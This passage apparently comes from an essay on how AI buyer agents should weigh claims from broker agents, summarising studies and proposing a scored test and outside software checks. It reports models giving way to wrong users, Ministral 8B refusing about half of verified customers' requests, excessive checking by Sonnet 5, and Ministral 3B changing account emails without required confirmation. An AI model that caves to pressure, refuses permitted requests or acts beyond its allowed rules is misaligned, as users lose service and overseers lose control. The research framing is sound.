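GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro were best at telling right users from wrong ones, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8, and gave way to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. Five of the seven models gave way more easily when the user cited a textbook the models could not look up, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Stronger wording usually made little difference, though it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give way. A buyer should therefore be at least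 as wary of a broker that cites a policy document the buyer cannot open as of one that insists.

Telling models to change an answer only for reasons that survive re-examination mostly made them less likely to accept any correction, right or wrong. When users claimed authority, Llama accepted 11% of wrong corrections, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of right ones, down from 99%. Of the three models tested with the instruction, only Llama got better at telling right corrections from wrong ones, and part of that gain came from Llama no longer accepting almost every correction.

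Basta and colleagues also tested actions, using a customer-support agent that was allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation, however the customer argued. Ministral 3B made it without confirmation in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the customer had claimed authority. So a model that gives way easily in an argument may still follow a clear rule when the deciding signal comes from software instead of the speaker.

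In both studies, the speaker was a user. Training teaches models to please users, so the same models might resist a broker more firmly. The finding about the system message seems more likely to apply to brokers too, because it depends less on who is applying the pressure.

### Doubting everyone

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes two opposite failures in experiments with people. Credulous hearers give messages too much weight even though they know the speaker's incentives, while overcautious hearers give messages too little weight. Models can be overcautious too. Ministral 8B, for example, refused about half the requests from customers whose identity the system had confirmed.

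In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) measured excessive checking in 324 tasks with imperfect partners. The instructions stated the costs and probabilities, so they could calculate the best choice at each of three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of the tasks, so a model can judge well when it knows the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 made all three correctly in 62.3%. Sonnet 5 bought an initial check in 29 of 32 tasks where none was worth its cost. In one of these tasks, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected loss by 0.046.

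Sonnet 5 also missed information it could have gotten without a separate check. In each of 15 tasks, a slightly more expensive way of working with a partner would have revealed enough about the partner's reliability to pay for itself later, but Sonnet 5 chose the option that was cheapest at the time in 14 of them. Counting a buyer's checks would therefore not show how well it judges brokers.

An AI hearer can change its choice in response to evidence and still choose badly. In one task, the best choice was an ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet 5 chose too much protection both times: a performance contract after a success and an even more protective guarantee after a failure.

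An AI hearer can also doubt the wrong agent. In Chen's escape-room game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in the opening game, compared with 7% when it had no history. Claude Opus 4.6 instead checked the whole team more. A buyer that behaved like Claude would spend more on checking the other brokers after one broker broke a promise.

### Scoring a hearer on both failures

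None of these experiments asked a model to judge another agent's policy report. A developer could build such a test from brokers whose policies are known, either because booking software fixes them or because the developer has run copies of the brokers with higher bids. The table shows how four imaginary buyers might score on 100 true reports and 100 false ones. The last column uses the earlier stakes, a gain of 10 or a loss of 40, and assumes that 60% of reports in the market are true.

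| Buyer | True: accepted / refused | False: accepted / refused | d′ | c | Average gain per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible | 95 / 5 | 90 / 10 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −8.7 |
| Suspicious | 10 / 90 | 5 / 95 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Discerning | 85 / 15 | 20 / 80 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Discerning and cautious | 66 / 34 | 7 / 93 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The gullible and suspicious buyers are equally bad at telling true reports from false ones. A test with only false reports would make the suspicious buyer look excellent, although it earns slightly less than the 0 a buyer would get by refusing everything. The two discerning buyers are equally good at telling reports apart, but the cautious one earns more because accepting a false report loses four times as much as accepting a true one gains. The best value of c depends on the stakes, so a developer should not simply aim for zero.

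An assurance that every broker gives carries no information, so the test has to include other evidence about each report, such as the broker's commission, a log of past resales or test figures that cannot be right. The developer can then compare the buyer's choices with the best choices the evidence allows, as Chu and Huang do. Some false reports should come from brokers that are wrong about themselves and others from brokers that are lying. The developer should score the two kinds separately, since a buyer may catch one and miss the other.

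The buyer should also meet these reports in the middle of ordinary work, among competing offers and with a deadline. Asking it to review each report separately would measure an ability that it may not use in that work. The score should count the reservations the buyer makes, because what a model says about a claim can differ from what it does. The developer also has to test the model as a hearer, even if it is known to be a good negotiator, because in *Verification Required* (2026), models that were good at persuading others tended to be poor at judging messages.

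### What a buyer that fails may still do

Suppose the buyer scores like the gullible one in the table, so it usually misses reasons for doubt when they exist. On the simplest anti-reductionist view, it is still entitled to believe the broker, because it has noticed no reason for doubt. But Goldberg and Henderson require a hearer to be alert to defeaters, and Lackey requires it to be a properly working recipient of testimony. By either standard, the buyer has no default right to believe strangers who gain from being believed.

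The buyer can still believe some agents. It can accept forecasts from its own company's scheduling agent if someone else has tested them. Its safety then depends on the scheduling agent's reliability rather than its own judgement, much as a small child who believes a parent depends on the parent being reliable.

A suspicious buyer needs a different remedy. It may well be justified in believing some brokers, but it doesn't believe them. Its developer could limit how much it spends on checks and set a deadline for taking the best offer it has found.

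If a company's buyer agent is gullible, the company needs something other than the agent's own judgment to check reports from strangers. People also rely on outside checks, and Sperber and colleagues give the examples of professional certificates, court procedures and peer review. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) proposes a system that monitors messages between AI agents and updates a record of how far to trust each agent. The buyer's company could use ordinary software to confirm the broker's identity and block any large reservation until a signed test record or a guarantee arrives. The models in the customer-support study mostly heeded a signal of this kind, but the software would block the reservation even if the buyer agent ignored it.

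A separate model could check the broker's figures without seeing its offer or arguments, since models found the impossible interval when they reviewed it on its own. The checker should have to name the specific error, because the models in that review criticised every claim, including the valid ones. It would still miss some errors. The advertising scenario contained a probability too small for the study's design to produce, and no model identified this flaw more than 23% of the time, even when reviewing it on its own.

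The company should probably also have software do the final calculation instead of the buyer. When Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities in some of their tasks, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. A few lines of code can compare a probability with the threshold of 0.8 without such mistakes. The buyer would still find brokers, question them and collect their records. If it later passes the test for small reservations, the company can let it decide those alone and keep the software's limit for the rest, at least until someone replaces the model.
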